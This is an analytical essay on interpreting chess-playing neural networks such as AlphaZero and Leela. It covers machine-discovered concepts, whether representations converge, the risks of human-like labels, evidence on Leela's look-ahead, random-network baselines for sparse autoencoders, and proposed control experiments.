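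*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes asking the learner to predict the concept itself on new examples. In chess, a player could look at two continuations and say which has the higher value of *v*·*z*. In some pairs, the concept and the familiar idea that usually accompanies it should point to different continuations, so that a player who had learned only the familiar idea would choose the wrong one.

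Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that AlphaZero relies on the concept. Researchers would also need to change AlphaZero's activations along the new vector and check that its moves change as the players expect.

Another experiment, reported in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), included a control group. Successive generations of people learned a task from earlier players. In some populations, the first learners could copy machine players, whose strategy involved deliberately accepting losses. In the control populations, everyone learned from people. Both kinds of population started at a similar level, but those with machine players then earned significantly more, and still did so in the fourth generation, when the machines' influence was several steps removed. This is good evidence that people can learn and pass on a strategy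 that a machine discovered. But they learned from the machines' behaviour, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether researchers can extract a concept from a network's activations.

### The expert as learner

Researchers can test a familiar concept by checking whether the model's feature matches experts' understanding of it. Experts are expected to disagree with a new concept at first, so researchers can instead test whether experts later become able to do something they couldn't do before. That improvement is still an external check on the concept.

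Computer scientists have a related standard for machine learning, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) calls "ultra strong". A system meets it if its explanations help people perform better on new problems than they would by learning alone. In the paper's experiment, people trained on electrical circuits and were tested on two related kinds of problem. Some learned by themselves, some with explanations from an AI system and some with short explanations by experts. Learners who had started with higher scores were helped by the experts' explanations but not by the AI's, although people rated the AI's as better. The grandmasters' praise for AlphaZero's ideas, which they called "clever" and "very nice", is therefore weaker evidence than their scores.

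A learner's failure is harder to interpret than a success. For example, a grandmaster seemingly failed to learn a concept that involved giving priority to space over material. The concept may have been meaningless to people, or four examples may have been too few. The teaching method also matters. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes an experiment in which people couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply it to new cases once they had a definition that a computer had learned. Schut and colleagues taught only by example, so their study could easily have missed concepts that a good explanation would convey.

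A beginner might fail to learn a concept that is just beyond what a grandmaster knows, which is why Schut and colleagues recruited world champions. But there are few world champions, so a controlled study of new chess concepts will always be small unless weaker players can learn some of those concepts.

### Should strong learners share our concepts?

Researchers should expect fewer new concepts if strong learners tend to reach the same ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis, developed by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, predicts that many will, because the world makes some summaries useful to almost any learner. For example, the temperature and pressure of a gas summarize most of what matters about its molecules to a distant observer. AlphaZero fits this idea, because McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in its network, which had seen no human games. However,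 even a concept that is useful to every learner may not be the best one for a learner that calculates much faster than people do.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) go further and propose that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". Their main measure of similarity between two networks is the share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that both have in common. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks were more similar to each other. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that predicted text better were also more similar to the vision models.

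One reason they give is that each extra task rules out some representations. Many representations may be good enough to tell cats from dogs, but fewer will also work for judging distance and recognising rooms. They accept that models with different inputs may never match fully. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

Larger networks can also look more alike for statistical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity measures score unrelated networks higher when their layers have more units. Reporting the best match between any two layers also inflates the score, because deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304. When Gröger and colleagues estimated the effect of chance by shuffling which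 items corresponded, and corrected for it, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours were.

Researchers still disagree about this correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can remove the trend, so overall structure may be converging after all. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement extends beyond close neighbours but weakens as the measure requires distances to match more exactly. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says nobody agrees on what the networks are converging towards.

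Convergence between networks would not show that they share people's concepts. Networks can represent the same items as neighbours while using different properties, as the pixel-reading classifiers did. Many also learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so their similarities could come from those human choices rather than from reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence between models.

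The opposing view is that concepts become less familiar once a system passes human skill. In *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) says that Olah, an interpretability researcher, expected networks' concepts to get clearer up to about human level. On this account, weak networks lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use confused ones instead. Beyond human level, Olah expected the concepts to stay crisp but become "quite alien". His evidence came from image classifiers, and the part about stronger systems was a guess. The finding by Lomasov and colleagues that human concepts get harder to decode in deeper layers doesn't test that guess, because depth within one network is not the same as skill.

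Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, also expect the gap to widen, because superhuman systems will do things that people don't know how to do. But superhuman performance alone doesn't imply a wider gap, because a program can beat people by applying familiar concepts to millions more positions. Schut and colleagues list raw computing power as one possible source of superhuman play.

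The AlphaZero findings fall between the two views. The researchers compared the new concept vectors with vectors for known concepts, and linked the bishop concept to space and to recapturing pieces. They also suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it considers relevant, since it gives less weight to material and is more willing to switch play across the board. If so, strong learners may share many basic concepts with people but combine them in ways that no expert does. Probes for the familiar concepts would then succeed without revealing the new combinations.

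### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose giving machine concepts new names. Researchers have called one unit in a language model a "sentiment neuron" because it responds to whether text is positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call the concept something like "sentiment-M", to remind people that it may differ from human sentiment in ways nobody has studied yet. A useful word should also be general enough to reuse and precise enough to be informative, which rules out naming every tiny detail of a network.

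Researchers have tested a way to give a language model new words. They add a word to the model's vocabulary and use pairs of preferred and rejected responses to adjust only the list of numbers that represents that word. The rest of the model stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

Two of their three experiments taught a human concept to Google's Gemma model. In one, Gemma had never written a response of the requested length, but many of its responses reached that length when the prompt used a new word for "ensure". In the other, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, which random guessing finds within ten tries 69% of the time. Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7 and found the number only about 20% of the time, even with 100 tries. It did much better with a new word for diversity.

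In the third experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to convey a concept from the machine to people. They trained a word, "good-M", on the responses that Gemma itself scored highest and lowest. Gemma then gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely good-M", and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good-M", which included refusals to give a harmless recipe for tiramisu. The negative phrase was not in the training data, so the word combined with ordinary language as they had hoped. However, the difference was small, and they didn't test whether people who read the responses could predict Gemma's scores for new ones.

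Giving a concept a new name avoids the assumptions that come with a familiar word, but it also makes mistakes harder to notice. If a concept is labelled "knight fork", anyone can check the board and see when the label is wrong. A label like "Concept 23" can't be tested until someone specifies which positions it covers and what the network does in them, or teaches it to players who can then recognise it in positions they haven't seen.

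## When does a human-like label mislead?

A familiar label implies more than a list of matching positions does. Suppose the evidence shows only that a chess network finds moves whose purpose becomes clear later. If a researcher says that the network "looks ahead", readers will probably picture it imagining a move, then the reply, then the next move, as they do themselves.

### The form of the inference

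Anthropomorphic matching is an argument in three steps:

1. The model shows X.
2. Experts show X because of process P.
3. So the model has P.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because another process may also produce X. How much X tells us depends on how likely it would be without P:

odds of P after seeing X = odds of P before × (chance of X with P) / (chance of X without P)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a network has P, and that 90% of networks with P show X. If 60% of networks without P also show X, then seeing X raises the chance of P only to 27%. If only 5% of them do, it raises the chance to 82%. A researcher who studies only experts and one trained network can't estimate how often networks without P show X.

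In the human brain, later stages of vision send signals back to earlier ones, and some researchers had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require this feedback. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) found in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that these tasks may not require it, so a network that solves one may work without feedback.

The second step can fail too. Psychologists still disagree about why masters remember chess positions so well, so the explanation for a network that matched their recall would be just as disputed. Researchers also have to choose the human result before they test the network. Otherwise, if their prediction fails, they can find another human result that fits, as Litman did with Maia-3.

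### Does Leela look ahead?

The chess engine Leela normally combines its network with a search through possible moves, but the network alone is rated over 2600 on Lichess. It often finds moves that pay off only later. People find such moves by looking ahead, but a network could also find them using learned rules of thumb about what good moves look like. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked inside the network to find out which method it uses in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

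Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and removed the ones that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because rules of thumb might be enough for those, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. About 22,500 remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, which makes sense only because Black has to capture it with a pawn and White then gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The researchers count each player's turn separately, so the checkmate is the third move.

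For their first experiment, they made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations of one square, in one layer, with those from the changed board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move:

log odds = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)]

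where *p* is the move's probability. In layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. They also recorded the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than this one, the changed square and the first move's landing square. It averaged only 0.55.

The second experiment cut connections between squares. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Some other heads link squares that a particular type of piece can move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, the researchers took the heads for the piece that makes the third move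 and blocked the information they carry from that move's square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of Leela, so the higher accuracy must come partly from what Leela learned in training.

These results show that Leela's activations contain a later move in many difficult puzzles and that its choice of move depends on this information. Leela therefore probably doesn't judge only how the first move looks. But the results don't show that it works through the moves one at a time. It could have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook mate as one familiar combination, so that recognising the first move also brings up the third, much as a template can bring a plan to mind. Either process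 would store important information on h4. Experts probably use both, so calling Leela's look-ahead "human-like" wouldn't specify which one it uses.

Jenner and colleagues found no comparable effect for the squares of the second move, which is the opponent's reply. A player who calculates a sacrifice has to consider that reply, so the missing effect is evidence against step-by-step calculation. The evidence is weak, however, because they point out that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles and that hiding the opponent's best reply wouldn't make the first move look any worse.

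The choice of puzzles also limits the claim. In 83% of them, compared with 47% of the original collection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probe was not very accurate at that distance. Cruz also grouped the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the third move landed elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head mattered much, so the label "look-ahead" may cover several mechanisms.

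In another 609 puzzles, Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one promising line of play, and Leela often switched to another line. More than one line therefore seems to influence its choice. Leela could be comparing the lines' outcomes, as a searching player would, but two remembered combinations could also both influence the choice without any such comparison.

### Correct moves that disappear

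Even if Leela looks ahead, the result may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which first appeared in August 2025, identified 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, where the correct move would have ranked first if the network had stopped at some middle layer, but Leela's final choice was a different move. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and Leela chose a quiet move instead in 68.3%.

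There is reasonable support for the first half of the description "Leela sees the sacrifice and loses its nerve." When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' experiments on the forgotten puzzles, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for puzzles that Leela solved.

They also looked at forgotten puzzles where the first experiment showed signs of look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first in the second-to-last layer. When they cut the single connection in layer 12, the move no longer ranked first in 29.9% of these puzzles, so there it depended on information about the third move. In the rest, the information may have travelled by other routes, or a rule of thumb may have been enough to find the move.

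To find out why the correct move disappeared, the researchers used Stockfish's scores to measure what each layer's preferred moves would achieve. Later layers favoured moves that protected Leela's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They then used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to find the direction in the activations that strengthens the preference for reducing threats, and pushed layer 13's activations the opposite way. Leela's success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. The same push recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and random directions helped much less.

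The paper concludes that "safety priors" override the look-ahead. These are tendencies learned from typical positions, where they usually help. The experiment is good evidence that a tendency related to threats contributes to the failures. However, the push also led Leela to solve 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. In those puzzles, there was no correct answer to override. The push may just make Leela favour sharp moves, which would help in puzzles because their solutions are often sacrifices. Even in puzzles, Leela gained 519 solutions but lost 129 it had found without the push.

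Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move wins would help separate these explanations. If the push made Leela play bad sacrifices almost as readily as good ones, "makes Leela more aggressive" would describe the push better than "lets the look-ahead through".

The researchers ruled out one other explanation, that Leela's training had favoured the safe move. Leela's network learns to imitate the results of its own search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move, so training on these positions would have favoured the solution. These findings are not evidence that Leela has anything like nerves. "Safety" is the researchers' name for a group of Stockfish scores, and the paper doesn't identify how the network implements the tendency.

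### Good labels from untrained networks

A label can pass a test even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. A separate language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new examples activated the feature.

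In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies often scored about as well as those from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared.

This is probably because even a random network responds similarly each time it receives the same word. An autoencoder can then find a feature for, say, "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will be accurate, but it isn't evidence of what the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activated each feature. Features in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained models, but still responded to only one or a few in random ones.

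Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningful, but they don't claim that the features are meaningless. They mention cases where the control separates trained from random networks. Scores for random networks were lower in their smaller models, and Karvonen and colleagues extracted far more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because words and their meanings are naturally rare, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be.

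How strongly a matching label indicates learning probably also depends on the model's input. Karvonen and colleagues' chess model receives only a list of moves, so it has to work out where the pieces stand, whereas Leela receives the position itself. An untrained copy of Leela might therefore contain a good feature for "enemy knight", which had perfect precision and recall in the transcoder study. It is much less likely to contain one for "square where the enemy queen threatens mate", so a match on that label is better evidence of learning.

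In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but made part of the autoencoder random. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for label quality, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored 0.73, against 0.72, on a test of whether changing features produces precise changes in the model's output. So passing even a causal test may not show that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

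The random baselines were not completely random, though. In one of them, each feature's direction could move away from its random starting point as long as the cosine between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 that they are at right angles.) Suppose *r* is the starting direction and *t* is a useful direction at right angles to it, both of length one. The autoencoder could learn

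*d* = 0.8*r* + 0.6*t*

which stays within the limit but has a cosine of 0.6 with *t*. A high score for this baseline could therefore come partly from learning.

Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they knew which features the autoencoders should recover. They generated activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and tested four types of autoencoder. Three types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder applied to a chess model could likewise miss a rare but important concept even if its overall scores were good.

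### Is it a bias to expect human-like processes?

The mistakes so far have come from crediting a network with too much, but some psychologists and philosophers think that researchers also credit networks with too little. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) separates what a system can do in principle (its competence) from what it does in a particular test (its performance). Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they apparently know something about falling objects that they are too clumsy to show when handling toys.

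Some image classifiers confidently label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", which no person would do unprompted. But when people had to choose from the classifiers' own list of labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. Part of the apparent difference between people and classifiers came from the answers each was allowed to give.

Leela also does better on a different test. Its network has a second output that estimates who will win. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela chose. This test is easier because the correct move is already on the board, but it shows that the network can recognise a good position even when it fails to choose the move that leads there.

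Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failure always shows a lack of competence. One reason they give that a competent model can fail is interference between mechanisms. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic used to tell the time on a clock) can learn a general method and still give wrong answers, because memorised answers interfere with it until later training removes them. The forgotten puzzles look like another example.

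They call a second error "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a network lacks a real ability if it works differently from people. A network with a reliable general method for adding can add, even if no person would use that method, but one that has only memorised a long list of sums can't. By this standard, Leela's look-ahead can be real even if Leela doesn't calculate as a grandmaster does.

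In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, Buckner (2021) argues that critics often compare networks with an exaggerated picture of human thought. They complain, for instance, that networks need far more examples than people do. Buckner replies that a baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes receives 6,000 views of it, at about ten images per second, and that replaying the memory during sleep could bring the total to tens of thousands. It is debatable whether each view should count as a separate example, but counting the whole session as one is clearly unfair.

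Leela doesn't examine every reply, so a researcher could make a similar mistake in chess and conclude that it doesn't look ahead. People don't examine every reply when they look ahead either, and the model that van Opheusden and colleagues fitted to human players drops unpromising moves.

These arguments don't justify anthropomorphic matching, and Millière and Rathkopf warn against replacing one bias with the other. Researchers can decode a feature that contributes little to what a network does, and so project human concepts onto the network. The two warnings are compatible because they concern different claims. The claim that Leela uses later moves to choose the current one is about what the network can do, and it can be true even if the process isn't human. Success at puzzles can't establish that Leela calculates as players do, because that claim is about the process itself.

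The idea of hidden competence carries a risk, because a researcher can blame any failure on interference. That explanation is credible only if the researcher names the interfering factor and shows that removing it restores performance on new examples. A fair test can also provide evidence that an ability is missing. Firestone describes a chimpanzee that researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of speech. It learned some signs but not the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack linguistic competence.

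### Controls that could prove a label wrong

Suppose a researcher claims that a feature in Leela tracks danger to the king as strong players judge it. Each control below tests a different way the claim could be wrong.

| Control | What else could explain the match | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | The input or the network's design already provides the concept | The best feature in an untrained copy fits the experts' ratings about as well |
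| Rival labels | The feature follows something that often accompanies danger, such as open lines | The rival label predicts the feature better where the two labels disagree |
| Blind raters | People find what the label tells them to look for | Raters who don't know which label belongs to the feature pick the right one no more often than chance |
| Novices as well as experts | Anyone would notice the same thing | The feature fits novices' ratings as well as experts' |
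| New kinds of input | The match depends on familiar arrangements of pieces | Experts still agree about danger in Chess960, but the feature no longer follows their ratings |
| Causal interventions | The network contains the concept but doesn't use it | Changing the feature affects the choice between safe and risky moves no more than an equal change in a random direction |

The result of the first control depends on how the researcher randomises the network. Heap and colleagues found that copies whose random weights had the same average size and spread as the trained ones behaved more like the trained network than the same network did before training. Comparing against several kinds of random copy is therefore better than using one. The researcher also has to search the same number of features in each network, because the best match among 16,000 features will look good partly by luck.

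The rival label for look-ahead is "recalls a familiar combination". To test between them, a researcher could take puzzles like the one with the rook on h4 and add a distant black piece that can capture the rook there. A network that works out the consequences should usually stop representing the rook move as the next step, whereas one that only recalls the combination should continue to. If a probe still predicted the rook move after the change, and the move still affected Leela's choice, that would be evidence against look-ahead.

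As with heatmaps, blind raters should also see some features from untrained networks or with the wrong labels. Otherwise, raters who approve of everything will seem to confirm the labels.

If the feature matches novices' ratings as well as it matches experts', the label "king danger" could still be accurate, but the result would undermine the claim that the feature captures something experts have learned. The two groups' ratings need to be similarly reliable for this comparison to work. If novices' answers vary a lot from day to day, the feature will fit them less well even if it responds only to things everyone notices.

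A failure on new kinds of input is also ambiguous, because the forgotten puzzles show that a network can contain the right information and still play the wrong move. The researcher should check the feature's activity in Chess960 as well as the moves Leela plays. If the feature still follows experts' ratings but the moves are poor, the label may be right and something else may be causing them.

Causal interventions are most convincing when the researcher predicts which moves will change and which won't. Jenner and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they blocked the heads for the wrong type of piece and found little effect. Increasing the king-danger feature's activity should make Leela more likely to defend its king, but shouldn't change its choice between two equally safe captures. If both choices changed by the same amount, the feature would probably do something more general than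 the label implies.
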